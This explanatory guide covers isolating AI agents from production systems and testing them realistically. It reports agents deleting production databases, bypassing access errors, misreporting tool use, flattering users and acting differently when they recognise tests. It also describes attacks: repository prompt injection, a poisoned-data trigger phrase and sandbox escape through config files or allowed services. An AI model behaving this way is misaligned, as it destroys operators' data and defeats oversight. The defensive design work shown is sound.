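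Within each account, ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that somebody assess the risk of granting them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity and keys, listed in a registry, and want services to refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. If the shop's coding agent used an engineer's key, nobody could tell from the logs which of them had run a command.

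Services also need to check permissions every time they are used, not only at start-up as they do in the agencies' ticket-sorting scenario. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

Long-lived keys are dangerous partly because people forget them. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the chip company's in-house team of test attackers, recommends starting each sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only what the task needs. A broker, a program that the agent cannot get into, can issue short-lived tokens on request. If the shop's tokens last an hour, one found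 in last week's log is useless, though a thief who controls the machine that requests the tokens can still get new ones.

In production, the support model never holds the payment key. It sends refund requests to a separate service that does. When a customer logs in and opens a chat, the shop issues a token that lasts fifteen minutes and covers only that customer's orders. Before paying a refund, the service checks that the order belongs to the customer, that it hasn't already been refunded, and that the amount is no more than $100. Someone who talks the model into requesting refunds can therefore get them only on their own orders.

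One customer could still have thirty orders, so the service also caps automatic refunds at $200 per customer per month and $8,000 per day for the whole shop. If the service works correctly, a faulty or manipulated model can't pay out more than $8,000 in a day. However, if a fraudster uses up the daily cap, honest customers have to wait for staff to handle their refunds.

More fine-grained permissions do not always improve security. AWS warns in its guidance on building agents that overly complex access controls lead to misunderstandings and to workarounds that compromise security. For example, an engineer who needs three approvals to read an error message will probably ask a colleague to paste it into a chat.

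### Network connections

Sandboxes in the shop's development environment can connect only to addresses on a short list. NVIDIA counts this among its three mandatory controls. Its main concern is that an attacker could hide instructions in a code repository that make a coding agent send out the company's keys or open a remote connection for the attacker. The other two controls stop the agent from writing files outside its workspace and from changing any of its own configuration files. Some of those files contain commands that run automatically outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them may be able to escape.

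The operating system has to enforce these limits because the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the resulting program does. For example, the shop's agent might run an approved test script that opens the forbidden connection. NVIDIA also prefers full virtual machines to lighter containers, because code in a container shares the core of the host's operating system and can attack flaws in it. The shop destroys each sandbox when its task ends so that keys and code from old jobs don't pile up.

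No machine in development can open a connection to production at all. The export program sends conversations out from the production side.

In staging, the list of allowed addresses includes the payment company's test service but not the live one. If someone copies the live payment key into staging, the refund requests still can't reach the live service. Suppose a stray key and a mistake in the network rules each turn up in one release in 50. If the two are independent, they coincide in one release in 2,500. They may well not be independent, because someone who copies all of production's settings could bring over both the key and the list of addresses.

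Some payment companies receive test and live requests at the same address and tell them apart only by the key. A rule based on addresses can't separate the two, so the shop would need its own dummy payment service in staging.

Every address on the list is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through a permitted service that could download packages. The shop can load approved packages onto a server that has no internet connection, though engineers will then have to wait for new ones. It should also regularly test whether agents can get past communication barriers, monitors and approval steps, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

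### Promotion

The trained model is now a file in development, and it has to reach production without any developer getting access there. At the shop, an automatic release program copies the file only if it has a valid signature and somebody who did not build the model has approved it. OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying the material that shapes an agent's behaviour.

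That material includes the model's standing instructions, or prompt, as well as its weights. If an engineer at a shop changes the prompt from "refund damaged goods" to "refund unhappy customers", the weights and their signature stay the same, but the shop's costs may double. AWS recommends that changes to a production prompt go through the same peer review, automated testing and approval as changes to code. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of prompt changes.

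ETSI requires security testing before release but only recommends that the testers be independent. Independence helps most with mistakes the builder has not thought of. The engineer who wrote the refund tool will test it with missing and misspelt order numbers, but a reviewer may be the first to try another customer's order number.

The release should be gradual. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to go further and when to cut back. The shop receives about 200 refund requests a day and at first gives the new model 5% of them, or ten a day. Suppose the model wrongly approves one request in 100. After a week it has handled 70 requests, and the chance that it has wrongly approved at least one is only about even. If its share rises to 50% in the second week, it handles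 700 more and will almost certainly approve at least one wrongly.

The first phase keeps losses small, but a week with no detected errors is weak evidence that the model is sound. Staff also have to recognise wrong refunds.

If a shop rents its model from an AI company, the company can update the model without going through the shop's release program. ETSI recommends that developers help customers evaluate such changes, for example with preview access and versioned interfaces. A versioned interface lets the shop stay on the old model until it has tested the new one.

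### Backups and approvals

The new model is live, and another customer reports a broken kettle. The model requests a $40 refund, the refund service checks the request, and the money goes out in the nightly payment run. If the kettle had cost $140, the service would have held the request for a staff member.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against letting an agent decide when it needs approval, so designers or operators have to set those thresholds. They list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records among the actions that should wait for a person's approval. AWS suggests a chain of approvals or an extra proof of identity for agents with permissions for mass export, modification or removal of critical data.

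A lower review threshold creates more work and may not make the shop safer. If ten of the 200 daily requests exceed $100 and each takes three minutes to review, staff spend half an hour on them. If the threshold is $20 and 120 requests exceed it, staff spend six hours, and a reviewer who sees that many similar requests may stop reading them.

NVIDIA warns about this habit but also wants a fresh approval every time an agent asks to break a sandbox's limits, because an attacker can exploit an approval the system has saved. Both concerns can be met only if such requests are rare, so the list of actions that need no approval has to cover the agent's ordinary work.

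People will approve some bad requests anyway, so the shop also needs backups. Every hour, a program in a fourth cloud account copies the order database. No engineer, agent or program in the other three accounts can log in to the fourth, and even its administrator cannot delete a copy until it is 30 days old. ETSI requires a tested recovery plan and recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, but it does not specify who should control the copies, so putting them under another identity is again a judgement. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the live volume also deleted the backups inside it.

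The shop backs up its models, prompts and permission settings along with the orders, because restoring the data does little good if the model still misbehaves. It also protects its logs. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them.

The fourth account has a privacy cost, because it keeps every customer's address in one more place for at least 30 days.

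### Three failures at the shop

Suppose three things now go wrong. A fraudster plants poisoned conversations so that the support model treats the phrase "as agreed with Martin" as proof that staff have approved a refund. Someone steals the development key of an engineer who works on the refund tool. And a coding agent in staging tries to fix an error by deleting the production database.

| Layer | Poisoned conversations | Stolen development key | Attempted deletion |
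|---|---|---|---|
| Data stores | Checks catch some of them | Thief can read only the masked sample | No effect |
| Accounts and credentials | Refund service still enforces its limits | Key does not work in production | Agent has only a staging token |
| Network connections | No effect | No route from development to production | No route from staging to production |
| Promotion | Tests probably miss the phrase; the signature is valid | Reviewer may spot malicious code | Stops the agent from changing production directly |
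| Backups and approvals | Shop can restore an earlier model | Shop can undo damage to orders | Deletion waits for approval; shop can restore the data |

No layer reliably stops the poisoning, but the refund service limits the losses by allowing the fraudster refunds only on his own orders, up to $200 a month per account. With 40 accounts, he could still take $8,000 in a day and keep the goods. He would have to place real orders first, which makes the fraud slower and easier to trace.

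The refund service doesn't check the model's replies. If the poisoning instead makes the model send customers to a fake payment page, that reply goes out through the chat window, which has to stay open. The shop would need a separate check on replies, such as a filter that blocks any web address outside its own site.

The stolen key exposes source code and the masked sample, along with any names that the masking missed. A more patient thief could submit code, such as a line in the refund service that skips the ownership check for one account. Only the reviewer could stop him, because the release program installs any change she approves in production. The service's limits on a poisoned model therefore depend on the review of the service's own code. With a data engineer's key, the thief could have both read a week of unmasked conversations and poisoned the training data.

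Each of three controls should stop the attempted deletion on its own. The agent's token covers only staging, there is no route to production, and production would hold the request for approval. The agent can still wreck staging, in which case the team loses a morning.

A deletion is harder to stop when it goes through the normal release process, as when Replit drops columns from production after a user publishes. If the agent's new version of the shop's software drops the column of delivery notes, and the reviewer approves this among forty other changes, the release program deletes the notes. Separate accounts and network limits don't prevent this, because the release program has permission to change production. The shop can restore the column from a backup and lose at most an hour of new notes, provided somebody notices before the last backup containing the column expires.

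### A minimum for a small team

A team of three cannot build all of these controls, so it has to choose among them. None of these texts contains measured evidence that the controls reduce incidents, such as a comparison between organisations with and without them. RAND ranks its controls by how much risk they could reduce, but it calculates the ranking by adding up weighted threats from published lists. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan, which measures popularity. NVIDIA relies on its team's experience of attacks.

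The following order, from most to least benefit for the effort, is therefore a judgement based mainly on the deletions and break-ins of 2025 and 2026.

1. Give production its own cloud account and database, and remove every production key from development machines and from anywhere an agent can look. For a small product this may take a day or two.
2. Keep a daily backup under a login that nobody uses for everyday work and no agent can reach. Restore it once to make sure it works.
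3. Put limits on payments and deletions in the software that carries them out, and connect a dummy tool everywhere except production.
4. Use invented or masked data in development, and delete the old copies.
5. Run coding agents in a disposable virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default. Expect to spend some days adding the addresses that ordinary work turns out to need.
6. Have a second person approve each release, start with a few users, and keep the previous version ready.

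The first step would have kept Lemkin's Replit agent away from his live records and left the PocketOS agent with no token to use. The backup comes next because it helps whatever the cause of the loss, even one nobody foresaw.

Other teams should reorder the steps. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on patients' messages should start with the fourth, because a leaked record, unlike a deleted one, can't be recovered. A team that tests whether models can hack should not start testing until the fifth is in place.

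A team of three can put off signing models, because the person who trains the model will often hold the signing key too, and an attacker who took over her laptop could sign any model. The team can also reduce the five data areas to two, one for raw records and one for everything else, as long as the coding agents can open only the second.

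## Testing realistically without live access

Invented customers, masked conversations and a dummy refund tool keep a shop's real customers safe during testing, but they also make the test less like the work the model will do after release. The main objection to strict separation is that test results may not hold in production, and almost every measure that protects live systems widens the difference between the two environments. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* asks for a test environment that resembles production closely enough to give valid findings, yet is separate enough that a simulated attack cannot reach real resources.

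### Data and tools that do not match

The shop's invented customers each have one order and one problem. A model can handle all of them correctly and still refund the wrong order when a real customer asks about two orders in one message, or comes back after a week and mentions "the other kettle".

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT by having them answer past conversations. The forecasts were more accurate with recent ChatGPT conversations, where they were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, than with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, where the factor was 2.44.

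In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that public data gave errors about 37 times as large when predicting the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, as when predicting other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, making them a poor match for an agent's long task.

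Recent data can also be unrepresentative if it comes from people who use the model differently from its eventual users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated release of the model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own employees. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently.

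Simulated tools cause a different problem when they leave out the failures that real tools produce. The shop's dummy refund tool responds to every request immediately, but the real payment service sometimes pays a refund and then loses the connection before confirming it. A model that has never encountered a missing confirmation may wrongly tell the customer that the refund failed and offer store credit as well. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so these failures are among the situations most worth testing.

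Their worst forecast came from an inaccurate test environment. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error remained when they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use, so a mismatch in the data was not the main cause. They suspect that their test software generated replies differently from the live product, a fault they have since corrected. With a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

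### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up on OpenAI's research blog, discusses that figure.

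The researchers studied a part of OpenAI's o3 training in which the company rewarded the model for solving problems and had not yet given it any safety training. They ran versions of the model through tests that tempt it into misconduct, such as falsifying a log, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned that its conduct was being tested. Such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases, although the training had included no tests of this kind. On tests of ability, they stayed at zero throughout.

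The figure comes from one training run, though OpenAI has seen a similar rise in reasoning about grading and oversight in newer runs. It counts only what the model wrote down. The September study found that this awareness affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved, but more awareness did not always reduce misbehavior. In one test, the misbehavior rate ended close to where it started.

Later safety training made the results harder to interpret. In the log test, reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

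Newer studies measure more directly whether models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test records and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. However, a model that can answer this question when asked may never consider it unprompted.

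A model may also represent the difference between tests and real use internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. This does not establish that the models act on the difference.

Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and standard tests, all with GPT-5.2:

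| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Test designers can remove these clues, and replayed conversations contain far fewer of them.

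However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, but a new model has to continue its predecessor's. That could matter, because Li and colleagues found that judgements about whether a conversation is real depend partly on which model wrote it, even after another model has rewritten the last nine messages. The one direct check is reassuring, because when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release. Counting these mentions may be less informative for later models, since OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

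### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a large retailer runs its support model through 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The retailer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the retailer cannot establish that from 3,000 clean runs. If it handles 100,000 live conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 failures a day.

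After n clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. To lower it to one failure a day, the retailer would need 300,000 clean runs. Sheahan and Carroll make the same calculation in reverse. With 100,000 samples, they find, a failure has to occur about 0.003% of the time for researchers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The limit is higher if the runs are not independent. The retailer may have written 150 scenarios and run each one 20 times. If each scenario gives nearly the same result every time, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 2%, or 2,000 failures a day.

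Even a correct calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 runs are evidence about live use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, or 1,000 failures a day. If one live conversation in ten involves two orders and no test did, the results set no limit for those conversations, and the model could mishandle all 10,000 of them every day.

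GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the failure rate can change between environments. OpenAI gave the model very difficult hacking tasks and planted weak points in the surrounding test system, and Astra attacked none of them. In another test, Astra ran into access errors and similar warnings during office work and tried to get around them in 19% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the first result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

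### Replaying real conversations

Several methods make tests more like production without giving an untested model control of live systems. In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations and having a new model regenerate the last reply. Williams and colleagues then applied this method to four GPT-5-series releases.

The researchers' software picks users' messages at random from recent traffic and removes identifying details. It deletes everything after each chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, while an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, the researchers run the same grader on live conversations to check the forecast.

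The forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right. Where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold between models, they were correct in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The researchers also finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the results. Replay can find only what the sample contains, so a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear among a million.

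This realism requires users to give up some privacy. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts and anything with an attached file. These exclusions protect some of the more sensitive material, but they also mean the results may not hold for business users. Software removed identifying details but, as with any masking, it may have missed some.

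The method also favours companies that already have the traffic. Outsiders can use WildChat instead of private data, but forecasts based on it picked the better-behaved of two models only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Read-only copies and discarded answers

An agent's task is harder to replay, because it depends on files and services that have changed since. Williams and colleagues tried replaying about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the tools. The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original session and in others. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and read-only access to network services.

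A judge model then saw one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different model might still detect flaws in the simulation.

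A model with read-only access can still leak a customer's name by searching for it on an outside website. A read-only copy of the data is also unrealistic for testing changes, because an order the model cancels will still be open when it checks again. The retailer can fix this by using a disposable copy that accepts changes, but it then has another set of customer records to protect.

Shadow deployment runs the new model on today's messages instead of old ones and discards its answers. It still needs dummy tools, and it exposes each message before anyone has masked it. Customers respond to the current model's replies, so the test doesn't show how the new model would handle reactions to its own. Replay has the same gap, although Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

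### Releasing to a few users and widening permissions

The retailer can close that gap by letting the new model answer 1% of its customers, or 1,000 conversations a day. After three days it has 3,000 runs in real conditions. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, about three customers will have had a bad result, compared with about 300 if every customer had received the new model. The customers in the test bear its risk, often without knowing it.

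The retailer should choose the trial users at random, because employees and volunteers ask different questions from ordinary customers. It also has to detect failures even when users like the system. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed its trial with a small group of users because they liked it.

Permissions can widen in the same way. At first the model only looks up orders. Next it proposes refunds for staff to approve or reject, and the retailer can see from each rejection a mistake the model would have made alone. Then it pays refunds of up to $5 by itself, and later up to $100. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and access. They also recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

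Success at one stage is weak evidence that the next will succeed. A system that goes a month without fraud at $5 may still be defrauded at $100, because few fraudsters will spend a week on a message that earns them $5.

### When realism is worth the access

A more realistic test is worth the extra access when the team can cap the losses and can't use a safer test to learn what it needs to know, such as how customers react to a new model's refusals. If each failure costs the retailer $40, the three failures expected during the trial would cost $120, while a full release at the same failure rate would cost $4,000 a day.

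Other questions need no live access. For example, invented orders are enough to check whether the refund service rejects another customer's order number. Extra realism is also not worth it when the exposure itself does harm. A copied message about fertility treatment can leak even if the new model answers it perfectly. A team trying to provoke dangerous behaviour should not use an open internet connection for realism, because hacking tests have already reached outside companies.

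Irreversible actions are the hardest to test because the retailer has the least live evidence about them, even though mistakes there matter most. Suppose it wants its model to close customers' accounts and erase their records, and will accept one wrongful erasure in a million. It would need about 3 million runs without a wrongful erasure to be 95% confident that the model meets that limit. It can't collect those runs live, because every failure would destroy somebody's records, and in a simulation the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

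For many actions, the retailer can remove the difficulty by adding a delay, such as 48 hours before an erasure takes effect. Staff can then see what the model tries to do in real conditions and cancel any mistakes they notice in time.

This does not work for disclosure, because a chat assistant is useless if its replies wait 48 hours. The newest models also still leak data. OpenAI reports that in a set of deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra, instructed to ask the user before risky steps, took no destructive actions but had a 4.5% data leak rate. The retailer can plant invented card numbers in a test and count how many the model reveals. Even if the count is zero, the retailer should keep the real card numbers where the model cannot read them.
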